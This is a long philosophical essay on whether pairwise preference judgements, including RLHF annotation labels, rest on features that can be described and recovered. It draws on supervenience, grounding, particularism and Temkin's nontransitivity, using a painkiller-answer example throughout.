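# Do pairwise preference judgements rest on describable features of what is better?

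## What a pairwise preference judgement records and what it leaves out

A pairwise preference judgement is a verdict that one of two things is better than the other. People make these judgements about meals, job candidates, policies and poems, often without giving a reason. Philosophers study them as part of the theory of value, and economists use them to work out what people want. AI developers collect them in bulk for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots to give answers that people prefer.

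Whenever someone judges one of two things better, we can ask what makes it better. Some feature of it may always do so, or only sometimes. If there is such a feature, people may or may not be able to describe it, and an outsider with only a record of who picked what may or may not be able to identify it.

A user asks a chatbot for the safe daily limit of a common painkiller. Answer A is short and states the limit. Answer B is longer and warmer, with some sympathy and a suggestion to rest, but it omits the limit. An annotator, whom the developer pays to compare answers, picks A. The developer's file records only that pick, so readers have to infer the reason, though most will think they know it and may well be right.

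### Five things that "A is better than B" can refer to

| | What it is | In the painkiller case |
|---|---|---|
| Betterness | A relation between two things, whatever anyone thinks of them | A is in fact the better answer |
| Judgement | Someone's belief that this relation holds | The annotator believes that A is the better answer |
| Preference | A person's attitude of ranking one thing above another | She favours A over B |
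| Choice | An action | She clicks on A |
| Pairwise label | The record of which option the judge chose, with no reason attached | The file lists A as preferred |

In an easy case all five line up, but each of them can come apart from the next.

Suppose the dose limit in Answer A is double the true one. An annotator with no training in pharmacy may well believe that A is the better answer, and she would be mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the danger that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, or favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful. Some philosophers deny that betterness exists apart from anyone's attitudes. They still need a way to describe an annotator who has got the dose wrong, so they too need some distinction between what is better and what someone judges to be better.

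An annotator may think A is the better answer but like B more, perhaps because she has been in pain lately and would rather read something kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which always belongs to some agent, whereas "X is better than Y" need not be a claim about anyone's attitude. Logicians write $A \succ B$ for both relations because they seem to obey the same formal rules, so the notation doesn't show which one is meant. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that the word "preference" itself has two distinct senses, which welfare economists have failed to notice.

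The same encyclopedia entry illustrates the difference between preference and choice with the example of Erna, a dinner guest. The fruit basket holds one last apple, and she takes nothing, out of politeness. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. She wants the apple in both cases.

A behaviourist will object that there is no gap between Erna's choice and her preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices and drop the mental state, and on that view Erna prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. A behaviourist can make this work by counting "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options. But then nobody can infer Erna's preference from her choice without knowing how she saw the options, which a record of the choice alone does not contain. An older reply is that people have preferences between things they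 can never choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery.

An annotator's choice may not show which answer she likes better. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three jobs she might be doing: extending the designers' judgement to new cases, giving independent evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as a representative of the public. If she is doing the first job, she should pick what the designers would pick, so she may prefer Answer B but choose A because her guidelines put accuracy first. OpenAI's researchers wanted this kind of annotation for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and among other tests they screened annotators by agreement with their own labels, with a cut-off of about 75%. Coyne also points out that many instructions leave the job unclear. An annotator told to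 check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own sense of those words.

The last gap, between choice and label, comes from processing. If two annotators pick A and a third picks B, a majority rule produces the label A, which doesn't record the third person's choice. Developers also often ask for a ranking of several answers and then break it into pairs, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes. One ranking of four answers yields six labels, though the annotator may never have directly compared the two answers in some of those pairs. *TaP* (2025), a framework that uses language models as judges, computes an overall score for each answer from its comparisons and labels the higher scorer as preferred, so a label could in principle contradict the judgement on that pair.

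An annotator can also give a label without having a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for annotators who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The exchange was identical in 44 of those 136, and the researchers classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", responses from people with no real view to report. One annotator rated the same stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

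These figures are for ratings of single answers, not choices between two. The 25 also come from a set that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so they can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. The painkiller pair looks like one of those, but a choice between two polite greetings doesn't.

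### What a preference dataset contains

A preference dataset is a long list of entries of the form

$$(x_i,\; y_i^+,\; y_i^-),$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^+$ the preferred answer and $y_i^-$ the rejected one. For the painkiller case, $x$ is the user's question, $y^+$ is the text of Answer A and $y^-$ is the text of Answer B. Some datasets store the two answers in a neutral order with a separate mark for the winner, which comes to the same thing.

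*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces an entry from PRISM in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer answer. It was more up to date, more courteous, more cautious and written in full sentences, but the entry does not show which of these mattered to her.

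In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) note that preference data record decisions but leave the reasons implicit, and that those reasons depend on context and sometimes conflict. A plain label also does not show whether the annotator found the choice easy or was close to guessing. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, researchers can often get timestamps and sometimes an identifier for the annotator, but usually not her workload, her breaks or the material she had seen earlier in the shift. They suspect that strain from such working conditions pushes many annotators' choices in the same direction, so that averaging would not remove the effect. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet tested it. Their description of a label as "a situated record of comparative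 judgment" holds even if the hypothesis is wrong.

Developers use these entries to train a reward model, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single numerical score. They commonly build one from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the reward model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones, using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge picks one answer over the other. Afterwards, they train the chatbot to write answers that score well. The reward model stands in for the annotators and can score millions of answers that no annotator sees.

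Developers use pairwise judgements even though model essays or marks out of ten would record more. Essays are expensive, and Liu and colleagues observe that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. For qualities such as tone or politeness, there is often no single correct text to write.

When judges score answers one at a time, for example out of ten, they often give similar answers the same mark, so the *TaP* researchers compared pairs despite the higher cost. Their judges were language models, so the finding may not fully apply to people. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a review of machine learning for sound and speech, lists simplicity and high agreement between annotators as advantages of ranking data. Coyne, however, finds from his reading of the RLHF literature that agreement is often low, which he attributes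 partly to vague instructions. Developers still accept the loss of the judges' reasons because comparisons are simple to collect and feed into a formula.

### Features, reasons and rationales

A feature is any property of an option. Answers A and B differ in many features, including their length, their warmth, whether they state the limit, and how many commas they contain. Most of these differences don't affect which answer is better.

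The word "reason" can mean a fact that justifies an action or a consideration that moved someone to act, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates them with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason that justifies it. But if ministers introduced the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the reason that moved them was their own financial gain. The same consideration can be both kinds of reason, as it would be if the ministers had acted to reduce obesity.

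In comparisons, a justifying reason is a better-making feature, which explains why one thing is better than another and does not merely mark a difference between them. The obvious candidate for Answer A is that it states the limit. An operative feature is one that in fact caused the annotator's choice, and it may not be a better-making feature. At the end of a long shift, A's shorter length could have caused her choice, even if she did not regard shortness as a point in its favour.

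Mistakes complicate this a little. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, because there was no infidelity. Likewise, if the limit in Answer A is wrong, the annotator may think she is picking the accurate answer, but accuracy cannot have caused her pick, because A is not accurate. The cause would be a feature A does have, such as a definite number in a confident sentence.

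A rationale is a person's stated reason for preferring one option. If the developer had asked for one, the annotator might have written "A gives the limit". That names a better-making feature, but it could still be false as an explanation of her choice if she chose A for its length. People may even reach a verdict first and find reasons for it afterwards. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences reports a similar view, that people's preferences about single aspects of the options are often rationalisations of an overall preference.

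### A reason exists, it is describable, it is recoverable

The question about reasons splits into three claims. The existence claim is that whenever one thing is better than another, some feature makes it better. Its counterpart for people is that whenever someone prefers one thing to another, some feature led them to prefer it. The describability claim is that one can describe the feature in words more informative than "it is better". The recoverability claim is that someone who sees only the options and the labels can find out which feature it was.

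One version of the existence claim can be true without the other. The logician Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished extrinsic preferences, which derive from reasons, from intrinsic ones, which reflect a person's tastes and have no outside justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* takes this distinction as its central theme. Someone who likes mint more than vanilla may have no reason to cite in mint's favour, yet its flavour may still be what led them to prefer it.

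Even if some feature makes one option better, it does not follow that anyone can describe it. A violin teacher hears two pupils play the same phrase, and one performance is plainly better because of something in the timing. She can demonstrate the difference by playing the phrase both ways, yet be unable to describe it well enough for a stranger to sort the next twenty performances. Perhaps an acoustician with the right instruments could, so whether the feature is describable depends largely on whose vocabulary counts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the appeal of RLHF by the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences". He offers this as motivation and does not argue for it. The absence of stated reasons is weak evidence that annotators had none if nobody asked for them.

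A feature as easy to describe as "it states the limit" may still not be recoverable from preference labels. Suppose every preferred answer in a dataset is short and states the limit, and every rejected answer is long and omits it. If each answer gets $w_s$ points for being short and $w_l$ points for stating the limit, the preferred answer wins every pair by $w_s + w_l$. An analyst who counts only shortness, setting $(w_s, w_l)$ to $(1, 0)$, fits the labels exactly as well as one who counts only the limit, setting them to $(0, 1)$. A thousand more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the two weightings. A pair with a short answer that omits the limit and a long answer that states it would, because the short answer's margin is $w_s - w_l$ and the two analysts predict opposite winners. But someone has to think of building that pair, and answers A and B differ in far more than two features.

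We also can't safely infer an annotator's reason from a rule that fits their labels. Suppose an annotator with no preference flips a coin for each of ten pairs of greetings. Any one irrelevant feature, such as having more commas, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten picks. An analyst who tries 5,000 unrelated features of this kind should expect about five to match perfectly, and each would look like the annotator's reason.

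## Supervenience: no difference in value without a difference in features

The existence claim is strong because it requires a feature that makes the better thing better. A weaker claim is that the two things must differ in some feature. This follows from supervenience, the principle that things cannot differ in one kind of property (here, value) without differing in another (here, features). Gideon Rosen calls this principle the "least controversial" thesis in metaethics, the study of what value judgements are about and whether any of them are true. Roberts (2018), in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, agrees that very few philosophers doubt it, but argues that none of the available arguments establishes it.

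### Weak, strong and global supervenience

The philosopher R. M. Hare gave a standard example in 1952. Suppose one picture is a replica of another. We can say that the two are exactly alike except that one is signed, but not that they are exactly alike except that one is good, because listeners would ask what makes it good and would not accept "nothing". Hare conceded that we sometimes cannot specify the difference, but insisted that "there always must be something". Franzén, in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*, finds the same oddity in talk about cocktails and stand-up routines, such as the claim that two drinks are alike in every respect except that one is tasty.

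A signature needs a further difference too, such as paint or ink on the canvas. Anyone who knows what "signed" means knows to look for ink, but on Hare's view, knowing what "good" means is not enough to know which difference to look for.

To state the principle exactly, let $F_w(x)$ be the complete list of $x$'s features in a possible world $w$ (a complete way things could have been), and let $V_w(x)$ be its value there. The list has to leave out value itself, or the principle would be trivial. Weak supervenience covers things in the same world:

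$$F_w(x) = F_w(y) \;\Rightarrow\; V_w(x) = V_w(y).$$

Strong supervenience covers things in any two worlds $w$ and $w'$:

$$F_w(x) = F_{w'}(y) \;\Rightarrow\; V_w(x) = V_{w'}(y).$$

Under weak supervenience, the right acts could be those that maximise happiness in our world and those that display virtue in another, as long as each world kept to its own rule. Hare accepted only this weak version. James Dreier objects that we know not only that nobody in our world is exactly like St Francis but less good, but also that nobody could have been. Franzén traces Hare's mistake to an old assumption that all necessity comes from the meanings of words. Hare also thought that with different tastes we would have been right to call different rooms nice. Applied to morality, that reasoning implies that kicking dogs would not be wrong if we didn't disapprove of it, which almost everyone rejects.

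Global supervenience is the claim that any two worlds with the same overall pattern of features have the same overall pattern of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) makes "same pattern" precise with a one-to-one mapping from the inhabitants of one world to those of the other. On the strongest version, every mapping that matches features also matches value.

The global form is useful when a thing's value depends on what else exists. Suppose a vase is precious because it is the only one of its set to survive. A vase in another world could have the same shape, glaze and weight but be worth much less because the other eleven in its set also survived. Value then fails to supervene on the vase's intrinsic features, the ones it has regardless of anything else. It can still supervene globally, and it can also supervene on the features of the individual vase if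 we include "being the only survivor of its set" among them. Both of the hard cases below will require us to widen the base on which value supervenes in this way.

### The comparative form, and why no duplicate is better

Betterness relates two things, so it needs a version of the principle for pairs. Write $(x, y) \sim (x', y')$ when $x$ has the same features as $x'$, $y$ has the same features as $y'$, and $x$ stands to $y$ in the same relations (other than relations of value) as $x'$ stands to $y'$. Comparative supervenience is then the claim that

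$$(x, y) \sim (x', y') \;\Rightarrow\; (x \succ y \iff x' \succ y'),$$

where $\succ$ means "is better than" and the second pair may belong to another possible world.

On one natural account of "better", this follows from strong supervenience. In the unpublished draft *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*, Bosco (2020) takes "A is better than B" to mean that A's goodness exceeds B's, much as "heavier" means having more weight. If each thing's features fix how good it is, then $x$ is as good as $x'$ and $y$ is as good as $y'$, so $x$ is better than $y$ exactly when $x'$ is better than $y'$. But comparative supervenience doesn't depend on this account, since it could hold even if things had no amount of goodness apart from comparisons.

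We can now prove that neither of two exact duplicates is better than the other. Let $a$ and $b$ be the duplicates.

1. Since $a$ and $b$ are alike in every feature and stand in the same relations to each other, swapping them makes no difference: $(a, b) \sim (b, a)$.
2. Suppose that $a \succ b$.
3. By comparative supervenience, $b \succ a$.
4. But betterness is asymmetric: if $a \succ b$, then it is not the case that $b \succ a$. So the supposition in step 2 is false.
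5. The same argument with the letters exchanged rules out $b \succ a$.

Both pairs are in the same world, so someone who accepts only the weak version can accept the proof. The proof shows that neither duplicate is better, but not quite that they are equally good. To show that they are, we could add Bosco's assumption that each has an amount of goodness, which its features determine.

Step 1 requires an assumption about which features matter. Suppose a developer shows an annotator the same chatbot answer twice, once on the left of the screen and once on the right. The copies differ in position, so strictly speaking they are not alike in all features, and the proof applies only if we add that position has no bearing on which answer is better. That is easy to grant here, though position could still cause her to click on one of them.

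Comparative supervenience is about betterness and doesn't require people's preferences to follow the features of the options, so the annotator who gave one stock reply three very different ratings is not a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* also describes a version for judgements, called "ascriptive" supervenience, which says that anyone who treats cases as different in value while believing them alike in all their features makes a mistake. The annotator may have made that mistake, or her situation may have been different each time. Two people can also rank the same two ice creams in opposite orders without either being confused, so if preferences supervene on any set of features, that set has to include features of the person.

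Supervenience also leaves open which feature makes one thing better than another. It requires only that value and features vary together, and things can vary together without either explaining the other. Being round supervenes on not being round, because two things can't differ in the first without differing in the second, yet not being round doesn't make anything round. In the painkiller case, the two answers could satisfy the principle merely by having different numbers of commas. Joseph Raz thinks that supervenience's failure to explain is a reason to doubt that it holds in ethics at all.

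### The arguments for supervenience

One argument for supervenience appeals to what we can conceive. If a bank manager embezzles a client's money, most people can't imagine a second act that was right but otherwise exactly like it, with the same amount, method, betrayal of trust, use of the money and consequences. The same is true of genocide and of insulting a neighbour's hat, and a single general principle explains these cases better than a long list of separate impossibilities. The nineteenth-century moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick also argued that, although we have to accept that some facts in physics just happen to be so, we can't accept that one act just happens to be wrong while another exactly like it is right.

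Alison Hills replies that we may simply be unwilling to imagine such things, because picturing Hitler as a moral paragon is unpleasant. She argues that in a less charged case, such as a lie told out of kindness, we can conceive of the act being permissible and also of it being impermissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an analogy to plutonium. Someone who has forgotten its atomic number can imagine a plutonium atom having various numbers of protons, but can't accept that one plutonium atom has ten more than another. Similarly, being unsure whether the lie is permissible is different from thinking that it could be permissible in one case and impermissible in an exactly similar one. Distaste also doesn't explain Franzén's examples well, since the thought of two identical cocktails upsets nobody. Hills may still be right that being unable to imagine something is weak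 evidence that it is impossible.

Hare's own argument is that if someone insists that one act is right and another wrong although they are alike in every other respect, we start to suspect that he doesn't know what "right" means. On this view, supervenience is a conceptual truth, one that holds because of the concepts involved. Matthew Kramer and Gerald Harrison question the inference. Perhaps supervenience is so obvious that we charitably assume anyone who seems to deny it is misusing the words. That assumption is less plausible when the person denying it is a philosopher who has an argument and otherwise uses "right" and "wrong" like everyone else.

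Even if Hare is right about competence, his constraint may be too weak. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Dislodging Butterflies from the Supervenient*, separates the intuition that we must judge like cases alike from the intuition that a thing's value depends on what it is like. He imagines an "addicted butterfly" that settles at random on a red rose and from then on settles only on red roses. A speaker could use "good" in the same way, applying it to one thing for no reason and afterwards to everything similar. She would be consistent, but her first judgement would not have depended on the thing's features. Strong supervenience rules out values that behave like this butterfly, because it ties value to the same features in every possible world. Rønnow-Rasmussen adds that even strong supervenience does not capture the direction of explanation, in which features give rise to value and not the other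 way round.

If strong supervenience is a conceptual truth, it seems to follow that for each good thing, some particular feature guarantees goodness as a matter of meaning, and few philosophers believe that. One way to avoid this conclusion is to combine two kinds of necessity. On this view, our concepts guarantee that a good thing has some feature or set of features that makes its goodness inevitable, but we can't learn which from the concepts alone, and we may never find out. A reason could then exist that no one can describe.

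Another argument appeals to grounding, the relation that holds when one fact obtains in virtue of another. If an act is wrong in virtue of its cruelty and the harm it does, and those facts make its wrongness inevitable, then any act just like it is also wrong. The claim of inevitability is the weak point. Roberts describes a view she calls radical holism, on which features that make an act wrong in one case may not do so in another, or may even give it a different moral status. In the same way, a joke can improve a wedding speech and ruin a eulogy. Defenders can reply that the joke is only part of the ground, which also includes the occasion, the audience and whatever else matters. But if they assume that everything together settles the value, they are assuming supervenience, which the argument was meant to establish.

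Roberts also thinks that the grounds of value might themselves be evaluative. Perhaps an act is kind because it is considerate, and considerate because it is sensitive, and we never reach a description free of evaluation. Both of her possibilities involve shapelessness, the claim that the things an evaluative concept applies to have nothing in common that we can state in non-evaluative terms. She argues that if these possibilities are even conceivable, whether or not they are true, supervenience is not a conceptual truth. Her argument allows that supervenience might still be true for some other reason.

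### Sturgeon on the lack of common ground

So far "features" has meant everything except value, but philosophers disagree about what that includes. Nicholas Sturgeon argues that every precise version of supervenience is "parochial", meaning that people who hold some established metaethical views should accept it, but people who hold others needn't.

Value may not supervene on natural features alone. If supernatural beings are possible, two worlds could have the same natural features but differ in value because of what those beings do. We could say instead that value supervenes on all non-evaluative features. But if goodness simply is pleasantness, as some philosophers have held, then pleasantness is an evaluative property, and two worlds could perhaps differ in how much pleasantness they contain and in nothing else. Saying that value supervenes on all properties, including evaluative ones,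 avoids both problems but makes the principle trivial. Frank Jackson proposes that value supervenes on whatever we can pick out with descriptive words, which assumes that our language has enough of them.

Sturgeon accepts that ethical properties supervene on natural ones, but only because he believes that ethical properties are natural. Tristram McPherson has tried to find a neutral base by excluding only properties that are irreducibly normative or can be defined only by mentioning such properties. Roberts adopts a version of this and thinks that all realists, who believe in facts about value, should accept it. For a naturalist like Sturgeon, however, the claim is trivially true, because no property is irreducibly normative, so the base includes value itself. Accepting it is therefore a substantive commitment only for non-naturalists. The grounding claim has a similar problem. Väyrynen,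 in *Normative Appeals to the Natural*, argues that philosophers who think value holds solely in virtue of natural facts cannot justify this from premises that they all share.

The dispute may not matter much for ordinary comparisons. Two printouts of the same painkiller advice, handed to the same person, are alike on all of these lists, except for trivial features such as which sheet is which. The hard cases are those where someone thinks a near-perfect duplicate isn't good enough.

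### Loving a person and not a perfect copy

Someone offers to replace your husband with an exact copy. Most people would refuse, and many would say the copy lacks value that the original has. But if the two really are alike in all their features, the duplicate proof implies that they cannot differ in value.

Rønnow-Rasmussen (2007), in *Love, Value and Supervenience*, examines a problem for theories that define the valuable as whatever is a fitting object of some attitude, such as love. He argues that we love persons, not bundles of properties. When we admire someone for her courage, her courage makes her admirable, but when we love her, qualities such as courage and wit help to identify the person we love without justifying the love. Under Hare's principle of universalisability, anyone who values a thing must also value whatever shares its universal features, which are those we can describe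 without mentioning a particular individual. Love of this kind conflicts with that principle, which would require anyone who values a person to value a perfect copy of her too.

The easiest reply is to widen the base to include history. The husband shared your past and the copy did not, so they differ even if every molecule matches. Similarly, if a forger copied El Greco's *View of Toledo* molecule by molecule, the copy would still be a canvas that El Greco didn't paint, and it would fetch much less at auction. The original and the copy are not duplicates once we count their histories, so the proof doesn't apply.

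Another option is to say that your husband has value *for you*. You then have to grant that if another couple were exactly like you both, the other husband would have the same value for his wife. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks lovers can accept this. The other husband is precious to his wife, but that implies nothing about his value for you. "Better for" relates two things and a person, and swapping the husbands while keeping you fixed changes who shared a past with whom.

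A shared past picks out the right man, but it can't explain his value, because on this account of love it is only an identifying feature. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers the theory that love turns some of the husband's properties into the ones that make him valuable, perhaps without your knowing which. He also considers the more radical idea that value might supervene on the individual and not on his properties, so that the husband himself is what makes him valuable. He sees no immediate logical objection to this. But if being that very person is part of the base, no two people have the same base, so within a single world supervenience no longer rules anything out. It would still rule out the same man being more valuable in another world exactly like this one, but that is much less than Hare wanted.

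Rønnow-Rasmussen won't simply exempt love from supervenience, because we can always ask what about a thing makes it valuable. Supervenience, understood as the claim that value and features vary together, still holds for love if we include more features in the base. It is less clear that those features explain the value.

### Temkin on value that depends on the comparison

In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), the philosopher Larry Temkin contrasts two views about what determines how good an outcome is. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on features it has regardless of its relations to other outcomes. On the Essentially Comparative View, its goodness can also depend on which outcome we compare it with.

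Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of “Better/Worse than”*, explains the difference with three populations. The numbers here are invented to fit his description. In A, 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100. A+ contains the same people plus 1,000 others at 40, whose lives are still well worth living. In B, all 2,000 people from A+ are at 72, slightly above halfway between 40 and 100.

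Suppose that inequality is not bad when it comes about only because extra people exist. The inequality in A+ then counts against it when we compare it with B, because the same people exist in both, but not when we compare it with A. Suppose also that something is lost when nobody lives as well as the best-off people in A. Let the inequality count for 50,000 units of welfare and this loss for 45,000.

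| Comparison | Total welfare | Equality | Loss at the top | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | +40 | not counted | 0 | +40 |
| B against A+ | +4 | +50 | −45 | +9 |
| B against A | +44 | 0 | −45 | −1 |

So A+ is better than A, and B is better than A+, but B is worse than A. Betterness is then not transitive, and we can't give each outcome a single score that reproduces all three verdicts. On an internal view with the same weights, inequality would count against A+ in every comparison. The first row would become −10, and the outcomes would be consistently ranked, from best to worst, as A, B, A+.

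The comparative view conflicts with the idea that the internal features of A+ settle how good it is, because A+'s inequality counts in one comparison and not in the other. But the view is compatible with comparative supervenience, because the pairs (A+, A) and (A+, B) differ in a relevant way: A+ has the same people as B but not the same people as A. Any other pair that matched (A+, A) in all these respects, including how many people the two outcomes have in common, would get the same verdict. The supervenience base only has to be broad enough to include relations between the two outcomes, though it would also have to include other available options if they affected the comparison.

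Bosco's account of "better" doesn't fit this view well, because on that account A+ has no single amount of goodness that stays the same across comparisons. This doesn't affect the duplicate proof, which uses asymmetry but not transitivity.

Persson thinks transitivity can fail even on the internal view, because things can differ in their features without differing in value. Suppose a pain-producing stimulus has to increase by two units before anyone feels a difference. Stimuli of 10 and 11 units then feel equally bad, and so do 11 and 12, but 12 feels worse than 10. He concludes that neither sameness of value nor betterness is transitive. A critic can reply that the example shows only that we can't always detect small differences in badness. On either reading, the stimuli that differ in value also differ in their features, as supervenience requires.

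## Whether every true comparison has a reason

Supervenience can seem to guarantee that every true comparison has a reason. The argument runs:

1. $x$ is better than $y$.
2. So $x$ and $y$ differ in some feature.
3. So some difference between them makes $x$ better.
4. So there is a reason why $x$ is better than $y$.

Step 2 follows from step 1, because neither of two exact duplicates can be better than the other. Step 4 only rewords step 3, since a better-making feature is a reason in the justifying sense. But step 3 does not follow from step 2, because value and features can vary together without the features explaining the value.

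### Why a difference is not yet a reason

Ten complete descriptions of possible answers to the painkiller question form 45 pairs, and each pair has three possible results: one answer is better, the other is better, or neither is. If someone filled in all 45 results by rolling a die, and betterness in every possible world followed that table, then pairs with the same features would always get the same verdict. Comparative supervenience would therefore hold, as it would for every one of the $3^{45}$ possible tables (about $3 \times 10^{21}$).

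In almost all of these tables, nothing makes the winners better. If the third answer beats the seventh, we can say only that the winner is exactly like the third answer and the loser is exactly like the seventh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar possibility for wrongness. Some philosophers think supervenience implies that all wrong acts, and only wrong acts, share some underlying property. But that property could be an infinitely long list of complete descriptions of possible worlds. Margaret Little argues that such a list is too specific to explain anything.

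Nobody thinks betterness works like the die-roller's table, and there is a respectable reason not to. When two properties necessarily go together, we expect an explanation. For example, scarlet things must be red, perhaps because being red is just being scarlet, crimson, cherry or another such shade. McPherson argues that we should be reluctant to accept a necessary connection that has no such explanation, and the table is full of unexplained connections. But McPherson's claim is an extra premise, and the argument needs it, or something like it, to get from step 2 to step 3.

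### Grounding, making and enabling

The extra premise could be what Nick Zangwill calls the "because constraint". He says that when we judge an act to be wrong, we commit ourselves to its being wrong because of some other property it has. He thinks this principle either is supervenience or explains it. If it explains supervenience, the tempting argument reverses the order of explanation, since features and value vary together because the features ground the value. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the constraint also applies outside ethics. For example, it would be odd to call a chess move winning without supposing that the rules of chess help to explain why.

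The grounds of a comparison have to include facts about both things. Suppose Answer A is better than Answer B because A states the dose limit and B leaves it out. Neither fact would be enough alone. Sometimes no single difference is enough. If B's warmth is worth seven points and A has three small merits worth three points each, A wins by nine to seven, but with only two of those merits it would lose by six to seven. So "some difference" in step 3 has to include several differences taken together.

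Some philosophers hold that a full explanation also needs a general law. On this view, Alice's state is bad because she is in pain and because pain grounds badness. Particularists, who doubt that general principles can capture ethics, will not want to rest every reason on a law. The particularist Jonathan Dancy separates the features that make an act right from the conditions that enable them to do so. Suppose Ann has promised to help a friend move house. Her promise gives her a reason to help, but it would not if someone had forced her to make it. The absence of force enables the promise to be a reason, but is not a further reason to help.

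The painkiller case has enabling conditions too. A is better because it states the limit, and this counts in its favour because the user asked for the limit. If she had asked how to pronounce the drug's name, the limit would have been irrelevant. Her question doesn't make A better, since both answers respond to it. But the verdict depends on her question, which wouldn't appear in a list of every difference between the two texts.

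This helps to explain why we learn so little about reasons from supervenience. To guarantee that A is better, we need the better-making features, all the enabling conditions, and the absence of anything that would spoil the advantage, such as a dangerous error in the next sentence. All of that belongs in the base on which value supervenes, but only a small part of it is the reason A is better. That part can therefore be the reason in this case without guaranteeing the same verdict in the next. According to *Naturalism and Normativity*, Dancy himself accepted supervenience in 1993, agreeing that things exactly alike in natural respects must share their moral properties, but tentatively denied it two years later.

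A critic can say that Dancy's distinction is only a difference in wording, because we could include the condition in the reason and say that Ann *freely* promised. Philosophers who accept some such distinction also disagree about which facts are reasons and which are conditions. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang counts a promise as only a condition, and says the reason to keep it is something else, such as the other person's reasonable expectation that you will. The existence claim can survive this dispute, because both sides agree that something gives Ann her reason. But two people who agree that she ought to help, and agree on every fact about the case, can still disagree about what the reason is.

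### Raz on intelligibility

In *The truth in particularism*, Raz (2000) defends a principle that would fill the gap more directly. He holds that value is intelligible, meaning that nothing is good or bad without an explanation. If an evaluative word applies to one case but not another, some further difference between the cases helps to explain why. The die-roller's table satisfies supervenience but violates this principle, because nothing explains its entries.

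In another respect Raz requires less than most versions of supervenience do, because the further difference can itself be evaluative. One letter of reference may be better than another because it is more honest. That counts as an explanation even if nobody can say in non-evaluative terms what makes it more honest.

Raz denies that supervenience gives any support to the intelligibility principle. The words in a language and the concepts its speakers have are historical accidents, so we may not have a non-evaluative word for every distinction we draw with an evaluative one. People learn "cruel" from examples and from its connections with other evaluative words, not by first mastering a neutral description of cruel acts. We could keep inventing neutral words until every evaluative difference had one to match it, but we could also keep inventing evaluative words for distinctions that the neutral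 words don't capture.

A defender of supervenience may say that it concerns properties, not words. Raz replies that we tell properties apart by using the concepts we have. If evaluative properties supervene on others, those others may be properties that we have never identified and perhaps never could. That wouldn't help us understand why one act is better than another. For that we need to know which features matter and why, and the general thesis doesn't imply any such claim. He concludes that because the thesis explains so little, we have little reason to believe it.

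In *The Irrelevance of Supervenience* (2025), Roberts reconstructs Raz's argument, which philosophers have largely neglected, and defends it against objections. McPherson objects that Raz starts in the wrong place. We begin with particular cases, such as the embezzling bank manager, and McPherson thinks the general thesis is explanatory because it unites them.

Roberts's defence builds on her suggestion that the grounds of value may themselves be evaluative. She looks at how people evaluate things, especially with "thick" concepts such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. If our explanations of why a remark was cruel usually end with other evaluative words, such as "humiliating" and "undeserved", ordinary practice doesn't show that there must be an underlying neutral difference.

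Even if McPherson is right that the general thesis explains something, step 3 does not follow. The thesis explains why neither answer would have been better if B had been a copy of A, but not why A is better than B as it is. But Raz moves too quickly from "it explains little" to "we have little reason to believe it". A principle can be well supported and still explain little, and many people accept supervenience because they can't imagine a counterexample. Roberts thinks the same observations about ordinary practice also answer that argument, but they are better evidence that we can't *state* a neutral difference than that there isn't one.

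If supervenience doesn't support the intelligibility principle, the best support for the principle is probably the oddness of denying it, which Hare's two pictures illustrate. But the principle can't apply without limit. Answer A is better because it states the maximum dose, stating it matters because an overdose can injure the user, and injury matters partly because it hurts. If we keep asking why, we will go on forever, go in a circle, or reach something that has no further explanation. Raz's wording seems to rule out the last of these, but the existence claim doesn't have to, because it requires that something makes each particular comparison true and can leave open whether the most basic principles of value have an explanation.

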